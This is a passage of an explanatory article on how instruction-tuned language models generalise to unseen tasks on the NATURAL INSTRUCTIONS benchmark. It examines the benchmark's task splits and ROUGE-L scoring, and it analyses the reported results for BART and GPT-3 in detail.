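# Generalisation of Instruction-Tuned Language Models to Unseen Tasks on the NATURAL INSTRUCTIONS Benchmark

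## Background: instruction tuning and what counts as an unseen task

Instruction tuning is the further training of a pretrained language model on many tasks, each presented with written instructions. The aim is for the model to perform tasks it was not trained on, given only their instructions. NATURAL INSTRUCTIONS is a benchmark for testing this ability. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) assembled its 61 tasks from instructions that researchers had originally written for crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online. The benchmark's 2022 successor, Super-NaturalInstructions, has 1,616 tasks.

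Both benchmarks keep some tasks out of training and use them as the test. Sometimes they hold out a whole category, such as every question-writing task. These held-out categories give the most direct evidence on whether instruction tuning teaches smaller models (here, those from about 100 million to about 10 billion parameters) to follow unfamiliar instructions, or only to do the training tasks and similar ones. This is hard to determine partly because "unseen" can mean many different things.

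### From pretraining to instruction tuning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of unlabelled text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), for instance, used about 750 gigabytes of cleaned English web text. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on a mixture of many tasks, with a written task description added to the inputs. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) uses this term; Mishra and colleagues did the same kind of training and wrote of "cross-task generalization".

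All this training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) sets out terms for using a model without changing its parameters. In zero-shot use, the input contains only an instruction and the item to work on. In few-shot use, it also contains some solved examples, usually between 10 and 100 in the paper's experiments. An instruction in NATURAL INSTRUCTIONS often includes a few positive examples, so a model that receives the full instruction for an unseen task is not working zero-shot in this sense, even though it has had no training on the task.

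Three pretrained models recur in the experiments:

- BART, from Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, learned in pretraining to restore corrupted text; its base version has about 140 million parameters.
- T5, the model of Raffel and colleagues, takes text in and gives text out for every task, and comes in sizes up to 11 billion parameters.
- GPT-3, the model of Brown and colleagues, continues a text from left to right and has 175 billion parameters in its largest version.

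BART and T5 are both encoder-decoder models: one half of the network encodes the input and the other half generates the output from it.

### Why researchers wanted a test on unseen tasks

By 2020 fine-tuning worked well, but it required a new labelled dataset for each new task. Brown and colleagues objected to this for three reasons. First, the range of useful language tasks is enormous, including correcting grammar and critiquing a short story, and for many of them a large labelled dataset is hard to collect. Second, a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset may learn accidental regularities in it, so that the benchmark score exaggerates how well the model does the underlying task. Third, people can usually do a new task after reading a sentence of instruction, perhaps with an example or two.

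*Learning from Task Descriptions* (Weller, Lourie and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving models the task descriptions that researchers write for human annotators. Researchers usually discard these descriptions once the annotators have labelled the examples and train a model on the examples alone, even though the descriptions contained everything the annotators needed.

*The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) gave GPT-2 slightly adapted versions of the crowdworker instructions behind three well-known datasets. GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3 with 1.5 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, mostly failed to follow them. This left open whether a model could learn to follow instructions by training on them. Testing that requires a collection of tasks with instructions, some for training and others for evaluation.

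Researchers had already trained models on many tasks at once, but they mostly scored them on those same tasks. T5 is one example. Raffel and colleagues put a short prefix before each input, such as "translate English to German:", to mark the task. Such a prefix identifies a task the model already knows but does not explain a new one; Weller and colleagues observed that these codes are often little more than arbitrary identifiers. In one experiment, Raffel and colleagues left a task out of the training mixture, but they fine-tuned the model on that task before scoring it. This measures how well a broadly trained model adapts to new labelled data, not how well it performs a task without such data.

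Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing unseen tasks in *UnifiedQA*. They scored a question-answering model, without further tuning, on 12 datasets absent from its training. But the model had trained on other datasets in the same question formats, such as multiple choice and yes/no, so the kind of task was still familiar.

### New inputs and new tasks

Mishra and colleagues put the distinction into notation. A task $t$ has inputs $X_t$, outputs $Y_t$ and an instruction $I_t$. In ordinary supervised learning a model $M$ learns the mapping

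$$M(x) = y$$

from training pairs of one task, and the test consists of new pairs from the same task. This is instance-level generalisation: the inputs are new and the task is not.

For task-level generalisation the instruction becomes part of the input:

$$M(I_t, x) = y$$

The model trains on instructions, inputs and outputs for tasks in a set $\mathcal{T}_{\text{seen}}$ and is tested on instances of tasks in a second set, $\mathcal{T}_{\text{unseen}}$. The two sets share no tasks ($\mathcal{T}_{\text{seen}} \cap \mathcal{T}_{\text{unseen}} = \emptyset$). At test time, the model receives the instruction $I_t$ and an input $x$ for an unseen task and must produce the output $y$ without having trained on any labelled instances of that task.

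One of the 61 tasks, used as an example throughout, is to write a question about how long an event lasts. It comes from MC-TACO, a dataset about common-sense knowledge of time. Under the definition, the question must be based on a given sentence and involve "event duration", which means how long events typically last. One positive example has the input "Jack played basketball after school, after which he was very tired" and the output "How long did Jack play basketball?" In a negative example, the sentence already gives the time someone spent on his homework, so a question about how long he did his homework is wrong.

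The instruction has to be an argument of $M$ because $x$ alone does not determine $y$. Another MC-TACO task in the benchmark is to write a question about how often something happens, and the sentence about Jack could also be an input for that task. A single model that handles both tasks therefore needs an input that specifies which one to perform.

Requiring the sets of seen and unseen tasks to be disjoint keeps the same task from appearing in both, but it does not limit how similar a seen and an unseen task may be. It also does not restrict the pretraining data. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) note in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which is in effect training data for question answering. "Unseen" in these experiments therefore means that a task was left out of instruction tuning, though the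 model may have been trained on it during pretraining.

### Scoring with ROUGE-L

The tasks range from writing questions to choosing labels. Mishra and colleagues treat all of them as text generation and score the output with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the output $o$ and a reference answer $r$, that is, the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Writing $|o|$ and $|r|$ for the number of words in each,

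$$P = \frac{\text{LCS}(o, r)}{|o|}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{LCS}(o, r)}{|r|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$P$ (precision) is the share of the output that matches the reference, and $R$ (recall) is the share of the reference that appears in the output. $F_1$ combines the two, and the score is $F_1$ multiplied by 100.

Suppose the reference is "How long did Jack play basketball?" and the output is "How long did Jack play?" The longest common subsequence is the whole output, 5 words. Precision is 5/5 and recall is 5/6, so

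$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 5/6}{1 + 5/6} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 0.91$$

or a score of 91. The output lacks one word and loses nine points. (Whether ROUGE-L tracks the quality of an answer is a separate matter.)

On a classification task with one-word labels, ROUGE-L marks a one-word answer as either right or wrong. For example, one of the benchmark's tasks is to say whether the answer to a question is a span of text, a number or a date. If the reference is "number" and the output is a single word, the common subsequence has length 1 or 0, so the score is 100 or 0. A model that gives the right label inside a longer phrase gets a score in between. "The answer is number" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/4, and scores 40. A model can therefore gain a lot on classification by learning to give the label alone.

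An average over tasks thus mixes partial credit on some with all-or-nothing marks on others. It also hides how the successes are spread. A mean of 50 might come from a model that does half the tasks perfectly and fails the rest, or from one that gets about half of the words right everywhere. Weller and colleagues proposed a measure that would separate these cases. It counts a model as competent at a task only if its score $\mu_j$ over all the instances of that task reaches a threshold $T$, and reports the share of the $N$ tasks on which this happens:

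$$C@T = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\mu_j \geq T)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the score is accuracy, a C@90 of 72% means that the model reached at least 90% accuracy on 72% of the tasks. Mishra and colleagues report mean ROUGE-L instead, so it helps to look at their results for each category as well as the overall mean.

### Degrees of being unseen

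How new is the duration task to a model that has never trained on it? That depends on what the model did train on.

In the mildest case, only the dataset is new. For example, a model that has learned to write questions about duration from one collection of sentences is tested on sentences from another. The 12 extra datasets of Khashabi and colleagues were new in roughly this way. Whether this counts as a new task is debatable. Weller and colleagues define a task by its allowable inputs and outputs and a probability distribution over input-output pairs. On a literal reading of that definition, changing the source of the sentences is enough to make a different task.

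Now suppose the model has trained on writing questions about event frequency, but never about duration. The duration task is new, but its category, question generation, is familiar. The model already produces a question when given a sentence, so it only has to change what the question is about. Even if it does not use the new definition and writes "How often does Jack play basketball?", four of the six words match the reference in order. The output would score 67 on ROUGE-L, so a good score here is weak evidence that the model used the definition.

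Unseen tasks can be even more similar to the training tasks. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) illustrates unseen tasks with ZEST, a dataset by Weller and colleagues that treats each question asked of a set of passages as a separate task. For example, "Are mountain bikes allowed at this national park?" can be a training task, and the question of whether the park has fish that live in caves can be a test task. The seen and unseen sets are disjoint, as the definition requires.

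If a model has been trained only to answer questions, question generation is an entirely new category of task for it. The model has seen many questions in its inputs but has not been trained to write them. For example, one answering task in NATURAL INSTRUCTIONS uses MC-TACO questions about duration, so a model trained on that task has already processed many examples of the kind of question it must now generate.

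A model instruction-tuned only on classification is further from the new task. It was trained to output labels, often single words, and must now write a full sentence, which it can have learned to do only in pretraining. It must also follow the new instruction despite a strong tendency to answer with a label. The new task is still not completely separate from the training tasks, since four of the benchmark's classification tasks also come from MC-TACO.

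The last two cases would both count as a held-out category, though the second is much harder for the model. So a score on a held-out category means little without the list of tasks that stayed in training.

Wei and colleagues called it "crucial to define what counts as an unseen task" and chose a strict rule. They sorted their datasets into clusters, which correspond to categories here, and counted a dataset as unseen only if instruction tuning had used nothing from any cluster it belonged to. When they tested natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they also removed the paraphrase datasets from training because the two clusters were closely related.

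Any rule of this kind depends on how someone sorts the tasks, and Sanh and colleagues concede that their sorting "is fuzzy". They note that datasets labelled as common-sense reasoning range from grade-school science to graduate-level theorems. They therefore grouped tasks mainly by format, and held out sentence completion together with natural language inference because the two might be too similar. They also define a "task" much more broadly than Mishra and colleagues do. Sanh and colleagues' 62 datasets make up 12 tasks, each a general ability such as summarisation, whereas the 61 tasks of NATURAL INSTRUCTIONS come from about nine datasets and can be as narrow as writing questions about duration. The claim that a model "generalises to unseen tasks" is therefore much bigger in Sanh and colleagues' paper. Mishra and colleagues allowed for some of this by holding out tasks in more than one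 way, from a single task up to an entire category.

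## The 2021 benchmark: 61 tasks and four ways of holding tasks out

Many of the 61 tasks were made from parts of the same few datasets, so how much overlap each of these methods prevents between training and held-out tasks depends on which datasets the tasks came from.

### From crowdworker instructions to tasks

Mishra and colleagues started from existing datasets that crowdworkers had produced, and asked the datasets' creators for the original instructions and the raw annotations. This gave them nine datasets, mostly of questions and answers: CosmosQA, DROP, Essential Terms, MC-TACO, MultiRC, QASC, Quoref, ROPES and Winogrande. (Three further tasks in their list have the source "miscellaneous".)

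Creating a dataset usually takes several steps, and Mishra and colleagues made each step a separate task. QASC, a dataset of school science questions, had 7 steps, and MC-TACO had 19. The benchmark leaves out any step in which workers interacted with a computer system, such as searching a large collection of sentences for QASC, because a fixed text cannot reproduce the interaction.

MC-TACO, the dataset presented in *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019), illustrates the effect of this splitting. A worker received a sentence and wrote a question with a correct answer. The question was about one of five things: how long an event lasts, how often it happens, when it typically happens, what comes before or after it, or whether a state is permanent. Two more workers then checked that the question required common sense about time, could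 not be answered by copying a phrase from the sentence, and was grammatical and logical. If both approved it, each added one correct and one incorrect answer.

NATURAL INSTRUCTIONS splits this procedure into 15 writing tasks (a question, a correct answer and an incorrect answer for each of the five topics) and 4 classification tasks that correspond to the checks. Almost a third of the benchmark's tasks therefore come from one dataset, and one task's output is often part of another's input.

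Mishra and colleagues split the instructions into small, self-contained tasks because they expected these to be easier for models to learn. Efrat and Levy had given crowdworker instructions to GPT-2 without splitting them.

### One schema, and one task in full

The original instructions varied widely. *NATURAL-INSTRUCTIONS* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, compared six sets. QASC's had no negative examples, and only Quoref's included a reason for every example. To make the tasks comparable, the researchers moved all the material into a single schema. The table shows the schema's fields, filled in for the task of writing a question about event duration.

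| Field | Purpose | Event-duration task |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Names the task and the skill | Writing questions that involve common sense about event duration |
| Definition | Gives the core instruction | Write a question about event duration from a given sentence. Duration means how long events typically last: brushing teeth usually takes a few minutes. |
| Emphasis and caution | Repeats short warnings that the original highlighted | The question need not have a single correct answer. |
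| Things to avoid | Rules out certain outputs | Do not ask for something that the sentence already states. The answer has to come from common sense. |
| Positive examples | Show correct outputs, with reasons | The question about how long Jack played basketball. Reason: it asks about the duration of an event. |
| Negative examples | Show outputs to avoid, with reasons and sometimes a suggested repair | The question about the two hours of homework. Reason: the text gives the answer. (No suggestion.) |
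| Prompt | Links the instruction to the input in one sentence | Ask a question on event duration based on the sentence. |

The instances follow the instruction. In one, the input is "During breakfast one morning, he seemed lost in thought and ignored his food", and the expected output is "How long was he lost in thoughts?" In another, the input describes hail crackling across the comm and a character named Tara returning to her seat at the helm, and the expected output is "How long was the storm?"

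A model could also generate "How long did Tara stay at the helm?" This question satisfies every field of the instruction, but it shares only three words with the reference ("how", "long" and "the") and would score 46 on ROUGE-L. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would therefore still score well below 100 on this task.

Mishra and colleagues edited the instructions that the crowdworkers had read. They corrected typos and ambiguities, and removed repetition, which they thought helps people more than models. Where they could, they added negative examples until each task had at least two, and they wrote the missing reasons and suggestions. One author made these edits and another checked them. An annotator then revised each task with the dataset's creators, in three rounds on average. The whole process took 5 to 34 hours per task. On average, the finished instructions had 4.9 positive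 examples, 2.2 negative examples and a definition of about 66 tokens (words or pieces of words).

To test whether people could still follow the resulting instructions, Mishra and colleagues asked independent annotators to do 240 instances, 20 from each of the 12 tasks that later served as the test set. More than 96% of the responses were correct, so unclear instructions are probably not the main reason if a model does badly on these tasks. But the 96% is an accuracy and isn't directly comparable with a model's ROUGE-L score. The question about Tara at the helm, for example, would presumably count as correct in the human check, but it gets less than half the maximum ROUGE-L score.

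### Instructions written before and after the data

PromptSource (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022), a collection from the same period, took the opposite approach, with a tool that lets contributors open an existing dataset and write templates for turning its examples into text. For a dataset of sentence pairs, a template might ask whether the second sentence is also true if the first one is, with two gaps that the program fills from each pair. Contributors wrote about 2,000 such prompts for roughly 170 datasets, and Sanh and colleagues trained their models on a subset of them.

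Mishra and colleagues stress that their instructions came before the data, which crowdworkers produced by following them. The instructions therefore contain the full definition of the task, including what to avoid. A PromptSource author describes finished examples, which is enough for a task like judging sentence pairs. For the duration task, an author could state that the sentence must not contain the answer only after noticing this from the examples.

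This advantage is smaller than it first looks, because many of the examples and reasons in NATURAL INSTRUCTIONS were also added later. PromptSource is better in two other respects. First, Bach and colleagues asked for 5 to 10 or more prompts per dataset, with varied wording and sometimes with the task reversed, so that the model writes a question from a passage and its answer. NATURAL INSTRUCTIONS has only one instruction per task, so a low score could come from an unlucky choice of words. Second, PromptSource covers 170 datasets, which makes it much easier to find test tasks whose text is unrelated to the training tasks.

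Both collections describe what a valid answer looks like, at least some of the time. In early experiments, Bach and colleagues found that prompts that listed the possible answers tended to do better, so they encouraged prompt authors to include them. In NATURAL INSTRUCTIONS, the definition for classifying answers as a span, number or date lists all three labels and explains when to use each.

The 2022 successor's developers gave up much of the detailed schema to study the effect of having more tasks, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *Introduction* to the project.

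### What the six categories contain

Mishra and colleagues sorted the 61 tasks into six broad categories to study how similar tasks behave together. The last column gives the number of tasks that come from MC-TACO, counted from the task list in the earlier version of the paper.

| Category | Tasks | Instances | Tasks from MC-TACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question generation | 13 | 38,000 | 5 |
| Answer generation | 16 | 53,000 | 5 |
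| Classification | 12 | 36,000 | 4 |
| Incorrect answer generation | 8 | 18,000 | 5 |
| Minimal modification | 10 | 39,000 | 0 |
| Verification | 2 | 9,000 | 0 |

Mishra and colleagues say that no two tasks in a category are the same, even if they look alike. Quoref, CosmosQA and QASC, for instance, each involve writing a different kind of question. The claim is fair for those three but less convincing for the five MC-TACO question-writing tasks, which all start from a single sentence and ask for a question about time that the sentence does not answer. These five differ mainly in which property of the event to ask about.

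The tasks in the minimal-modification category have little in common. In the earlier version of the paper, Mishra and colleagues listed seven minimal-modification tasks and a separate category of three tasks that involve writing longer texts. The published version lists ten minimal-modification tasks and the same counts for the other categories, so the three long-text tasks evidently moved into this one. It now covers paraphrasing a sentence, repairing a bad question, combining two science facts into one, and writing a story. If a model can do some of these tasks, that is weak evidence that it can do the others.

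One of its tasks also shows that a model can score high while failing the task completely. Each sentence in the Winogrande dataset has a blank that stands for one of two people or objects, and the task is to change a word or so to make the other one the right answer. In one instance, PersonX learns organisational skills from PersonY because somebody's schedule is "very chaotic", and the expected output replaces "chaotic" with "efficient". A model that copied the sentence unchanged would score 93, because every other word would match the expected output.

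Verification has only two tasks. In one, the model finds overlapping words in material from QASC, and in the other it picks out the words in a question that are essential for answering it. Neither task involves checking whether something is true, as verification ordinarily does, and any average for the category depends on these two tasks alone.

### The random split

Mishra and colleagues' main split holds out two randomly chosen tasks from each category for testing and uses the rest for training, which gives 12 unseen tasks and 49 seen ones. They chose test tasks only from those that could be scored automatically with reasonable reliability.

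The split keeps little out of training beyond the test tasks' own instances. For example, if the event-duration question task is one of the two question-generation tasks in the test set, only one other question-generation task is held out, so at least three of the other four MC-TACO question tasks remain in the training set.

Verification is an exception because it has only two tasks, and both go into the test set, leaving none for training. The random split therefore tests verification as a held-out category, and the average over the 12 test tasks combines ten tasks from categories seen in training with two from a category not seen in training.

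The earlier version of the paper used a different, fixed split of the same 61 tasks, with 26 for training and 35 for testing. Mishra and colleagues kept at least one task from every category in training so that the two sets would not differ too much. All five MC-TACO question tasks were in the training set. Because the splits differ, scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Later researchers have also divided the benchmark in different ways. *Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language* (2021), a paper on rewriting instructions to suit GPT models, kept the 12 test tasks.

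It did not train on the other 49, so they could not cause leakage. *ConTinTin* (2022), which is about learning tasks one after another, draws its training tasks at random from all 61, regardless of category. The novelty of its test tasks therefore varies from draw to draw.

### Leaving out one task, category or dataset

The other three splits each leave out one thing and train on everything else.

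**Leave-one-task**, the most permissive method, trains the model on 60 tasks and tests it on the remaining one. When the held-out task is writing event-duration questions, training still includes the other four MC-TACO question-writing tasks and the tasks of answering duration questions correctly and incorrectly. Those answering tasks may even contain some of the questions the model has to write in the test, because questions from the first annotation step were passed on to later steps.

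**Leave-one-category** removes every task in one category from training. Holding out question generation, for example, removes 13 tasks and leaves 48. The model then trains on no question-generation tasks, whether from MC-TACO or any other dataset. This split is therefore the most relevant of the four to whether a small model can produce a kind of output it was not trained on.

The categories overlap. Two Winogrande tasks and one MultiRC task require a rewritten question as output, but they count as minimal modification and so remain in training. The overlap is closer for answer generation, because when its 16 tasks are held out, the 8 tasks of writing incorrect answers remain in training. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the question is how long a company chairman spoke; "30 minutes" is a plausible answer and "9 hours" is not. A model trained to write the implausible answer has already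 learned to respond with a length of time. It must still take from the new instruction that the answer should be correct, and it would fail if it ignored the instruction and kept writing implausible answers.

Leave-one-category also allows training and held-out tasks to share source material, which could give away answers in QASC. For *QASC*, Khot, Clark and colleagues (2019) gave each worker a science fact and asked for a second fact to combine with it. One worker combined "Differential heating of air produces wind" and "Wind is used for producing electricity" to derive a third fact, that differential heating of air can be harnessed for electricity production, and then turned it into the question "Differential heating of air can be harnessed for what?"

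NATURAL INSTRUCTIONS treats combining the facts and answering the question as separate tasks in different categories. With answer generation held out, a model can still train on writing the combined fact, which contains the answer, and might then answer correctly from memory. Even if the training instances don't include that particular fact, they may well include a related one, because Khot and colleagues built 9,980 questions from 928 starting facts, or about eleven per fact.

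**Leave-one-dataset** removes all the tasks from one source, and Mishra and colleagues introduced it to prevent leakage between tasks of the same dataset. When QASC is held out, the model sees neither its combined facts nor its questions in training. Holding out MC-TACO removes 19 tasks, including all five question-generation tasks about time. Eight question-generation tasks from other datasets remain, so the model still practises writing questions. A good score therefore shows that it can produce a familiar kind of output from new material and under new requirements.

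Even the text may not be entirely new. Zhou and colleagues took MC-TACO's sentences from MultiRC, and MultiRC's 11 tasks stay in training when MC-TACO is held out. This is a milder problem than the one in QASC, because a model that has seen a passage still doesn't know what question a different worker wrote about one of its sentences. But seeing the passage does make the text more familiar than the name of the split implies.

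Scores across these splits are also hard to compare because the number of training tasks varies. A model tested on answer generation has trained on 45 tasks, and one tested on verification has trained on 59. When MC-TACO is the held-out dataset, 42 tasks remain for training. A lower score could therefore reflect a less familiar test, less varied training, or both.

None of the four splits removes both a category and its related source material. Doing so for the event-duration task would mean holding out 37 tasks, made up of all question-generation tasks and the remaining MC-TACO and MultiRC tasks, and would leave 24 for training.

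## BART and GPT-3 on the 2021 benchmark's held-out tasks

Mishra and colleagues compared BART-base (140 million parameters) with GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). For each split, they fine-tuned BART-base on the seen tasks for 3 epochs (full passes through the training data) and scored it on the unseen ones. They could not fine-tune GPT-3, so they only gave it the instructions at test time.

To measure what the instructions contributed, they also trained and tested BART without any. In that version the model receives only the input, between the labels "input" and "output", and has to guess what to do with it. In the version with full instructions, the definition, the prompt, the warnings and as many examples as fit come first. The scores are ROUGE-L:

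| Model and input | Random split | Question generation held out | QASC dataset held out | One QASC task held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no instructions | 13 | 6 | 37 | 20 |
| BART, full instructions | 32 | 17 | 51 | 56 |
| GPT-3, full instructions | 24 | 33 | 22 | 33 |

The task in the last column is writing a question from a science fact.

Instructions raised BART's score on every split. On the random split, its ROUGE-L score rose from 13 to 32, a gain of 19 points, or almost 150%. Mishra and colleagues report this gain as "+19%", using the percent sign to mean points.

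The true gain is probably a little smaller. The random split tests two tasks from each category, so its average should equal the mean of the six category scores. Without instructions, those scores are 26, 6, 0, 21, 33 and 7, which average 15.5 rather than the reported 13. With full instructions, the same calculation matches the reported 32, so the gain is about 16 points.

### Question generation with and without similar training tasks

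BART scored 17 on question generation when it had trained on no tasks in that category. In the random split, it trained on 11 question-generation tasks and scored 46 on the other two. It trained on about as many tasks in both cases (48 and 49), so the number of training tasks does not explain the gap.

However, the two scores come from different tests. The 46 is an average over two tasks, which *Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language* lists as writing questions about event duration and writing questions from QASC facts, while the 17 is for the whole category. GPT-3 provides a rough check on whether the two-task test was easier, because its training did not change between splits. It scored 33 on both tests with full instructions, so most of the 29-point gap probably comes from BART's training on writing questions.

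Training on other question generation tasks helped BART even without instructions. BART trained without instructions scored 26 on question generation in the random split and 6 when training excluded that category. Instructions raised the first score by 20 points and the second by 11.

Mishra and colleagues also tested BART on a second held-out category, answer generation, and varied which parts of the instruction it received:

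| BART's input | Question generation held out | Answer generation held out |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 6 | 11 |
| Prompt and definition | 10 | 18 |
| Prompt and positive examples | 20 | 18 |
| Prompt, definition and positive examples | 17 | 20 |
| Full instructions | 17 | 19 |
| Full instructions without negative examples | 19 | 21 |

On question generation, nearly all of the gain came from the positive examples. The prompt and definition together added only 4 points, and adding the definition to the examples lowered the score from 20 to 17. A model that has read several sample questions can imitate their form without using the definition. On answer generation, the definition helped as much as the examples did, but BART had already trained on writing incorrect answers, a very similar kind of output.

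A score of 17 also probably does not mean the model was writing sensible questions. A model that copied the whole sentence about Jack, instead of asking how long he played basketball, would score 24, because its output would share the words "Jack" and "basketball" with the reference, in the same order.

Verification is also a held-out category in the random split, and BART scored 7 on it with or without instructions. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the verification tasks are inherently harder, partly because they differ so much from the rest of the benchmark. The difference seems a better explanation than inherent difficulty. *Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language* reports that BART-base averaged 82 on verification after training on 5,000 labelled instances of each test task. A model of this size can evidently do these tasks, but it could not learn them from the instructions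 in Mishra and colleagues' experiment.

The largest gain in the main table, from 20 to 56 on the single QASC task, also came from the examples. BART scored 22 with the prompt and definition, and 55 with the prompt and positive examples. This may be because workers wrote QASC's questions by rearranging the words of a fact, so that "Rain helps plants survive" became "What helps plants survive?" A few examples make this pattern obvious, and a model that keeps the fact's wording will score well on ROUGE-L, since even copying the fact about rain unchanged would score 75.

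Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, shows the opposite pattern. With the whole dataset held out, BART's score rose from 10 to 39 when it was given just the prompt and definition, and adding examples did not improve it further. Quoref contributes only two tasks, writing questions and answering them, and BART had trained on both kinds of task using other datasets. The prompt and definition may have helped mainly by indicating which of the two to do.

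### Did BART beat a model a thousand times its size?

Mishra and colleagues stress that BART with instructions outperformed GPT-3 despite being over a thousand times smaller. It did so in three of the four columns of the main table, but in the held-out category GPT-3 scored 33 and BART 17. On the held-out QASC dataset, BART scored 37 even without instructions, well above GPT-3's 22, so its lead there is poor evidence that it follows instructions better.

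BART's lead over GPT-3 on the random split depends on the negative examples in the instructions. When Mishra and colleagues removed them, GPT-3's score rose from 24 to 44 and BART's from 32 to 35. GPT-3 was then ahead by more than 20 points on answer generation, minimal modification and verification. BART kept leads of 4 to 9 points on question generation, classification and incorrect answers.

Mishra and colleagues suspect that negative examples hurt GPT-3 so much because it can mimic the patterns in positive examples more easily, and using negative ones takes deeper understanding. The layout of the input may also contribute, since a negative example has the same form as a positive one, with an input, an output and a reason, and differs mainly in its heading. GPT-3 sometimes continued this layout instead of stopping after its answer. Given a fact about marmots in burrows, it wrote "What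 will be protected?" and then began to explain why this was a good question. In a smaller test on three tasks, removing the explanations from the examples raised GPT-3's average from 18 to 20, and removing the negative examples raised it to 23. BART may have lost less because it had trained on instructions in this format.

By contrast, the human annotators who tested the instructions said negative examples were among the fields that helped them with both question generation and verification.

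GPT-3 also had a limit of 16 tokens per output, or about a dozen words. The Winogrande task of changing a word or so to reverse the answer requires outputs of 15 to 30 words. If GPT-3 correctly produces the first 12 words of a 20-word reference and is then cut off, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.6, which gives a score of 75. The limit therefore lowers GPT-3's scores on tasks with long outputs, though it may raise them on tasks with short outputs by cutting off irrelevant text after the answer.

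The published tables label GPT-3 "not fine-tuned", but this means only that Mishra and colleagues did not fine-tune it themselves. They used davinci-instruct, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. In their appendix, this version scored much higher than the ordinary GPT-3. On answering Quoref questions with the benchmark's instructions, it scored 47 and the ordinary version scored 13. On DROP, a dataset that requires arithmetic and other reasoning over a passage, the scores were 10 and 3. The experiment therefore compares two models that had both learned to follow instructions, from different training data, and cannot isolate the effect of size.

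GPT-3's results also depended heavily on how the instructions were written. On the first task from each of four datasets, it scored between 4 and 13 with the original crowdworker instructions, which averaged about 2,500 tokens. It scored between 18 and 51 with the benchmark's version (about 950 tokens, without negative examples). The low scores with the original instructions agree with Efrat and Levy's results for GPT-2.

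*Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language* took this further with the same 12 test tasks. One of the researchers rewrote the instructions by hand, for example by replacing abstract descriptions with concrete patterns, turning prohibitions into positive statements and splitting a task into steps. The average for GPT-3's instruct version rose from 44 to 58. This score doesn't only reflect how well the model follows a given instruction, because the researcher spent about 15 minutes per task on each rewriting technique and checked the results on sample instances. Still, the same engine's score on the 12 tasks ranged from 24 to 58 depending on the input, while BART's best was 35.

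### Gains by category and by part of the instruction

The next table breaks down BART's results on the random split by category. Its last row gives a supervised upper bound, from the BART-base models trained on 5,000 labelled instances of each test task.

| BART's input | Question generation | Answer generation | Classification | Incorrect answers | Minimal modification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
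| No instructions | 26 | 6 | 0 | 21 | 33 | 7 |
| Prompt | 27 | 22 | 7 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| Prompt and definition | 35 | 24 | 50 | 25 | 36 | 7 |
| Prompt and "things to avoid" | 33 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 58 | 9 |
| Prompt and positive examples | 53 | 22 | 14 | 25 | 17 | 7 |
| Full instructions | 46 | 25 | 52 | 25 | 35 | 7 |
| Full instructions without negative examples | 52 | 30 | 50 | 25 | 47 | 8 |
| Supervised ceiling | 59 | 61 | 91 | 26 | 85 | 82 |

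The largest gain is on classification, from 0 to 52, and almost all of it comes from the definition. Mishra and colleagues think that a few examples are enough to show what a question looks like but not to define a set of classes. The definition was also the only field that the annotators called helpful for classification.

The score of 52 is less impressive than the size of the gain suggests. The two test tasks are to decide whether a passage contains inappropriate content and whether a question is a bad one. Both have two possible answers, so a model that knew the allowed labels and picked one at random would score about 50. Without instructions, BART scored 0, so it almost never produced a correct label, probably because nothing in the input indicated what the labels were. BART may therefore have learned from the definition which labels it could use, but not how to choose between them.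 BART-base can learn to make these choices from labelled data, since the supervised models scored 91.

On tasks that ask for an incorrect answer, BART scored 21 without instructions and 25 with them. The ceiling is 26, so there was little room for instructions to improve the score. The ceiling is probably so low because a question has many possible wrong answers and the output has to match the one in the reference.

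In the minimal modification category, the "things to avoid" field raised BART's score from 34 to 58, while positive examples halved it. For the Winogrande task, this field includes a warning not to change more than a word or two. Following that warning brings the output closer to a copy of the input, and a plain copy already scores very high on this task. Some of the 24-point gain may therefore come from more copying. Copying may also account for some of GPT-3's score of 73 in this category, which it achieved with only the one-sentence prompt.

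In the published version of this table, the bracketed numbers beside most of BART's averages are percentage gains over the prompt alone, although the caption describes them as absolute gains over the version without instructions. The prompt and definition together averaged 30 and the prompt alone 20, so the bracketed number is +50; the absolute gain over no instructions is 17 points. Full instructions have +60 beside them, but their absolute gain is 19 points. GPT-3's +11 is an absolute gain, as the caption says, but it is measured against a different model, BART without instructions.

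Mishra and colleagues also trained a separate BART model on each test task's own data, as a "loose estimate" of the best possible score. These models averaged 66, close to the 67 in the later experiment. The best instruction-tuned BART scored 35, closing about two-fifths of the gap between the score without instructions (15.5) and this estimate. The estimate applies to small models, and other models can score higher. GPT-3 with rewritten instructions exceeded the later experiment's estimate in two categories, scoring 72 on answer generation and 30 on incorrect answer generation.

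### The number of training tasks

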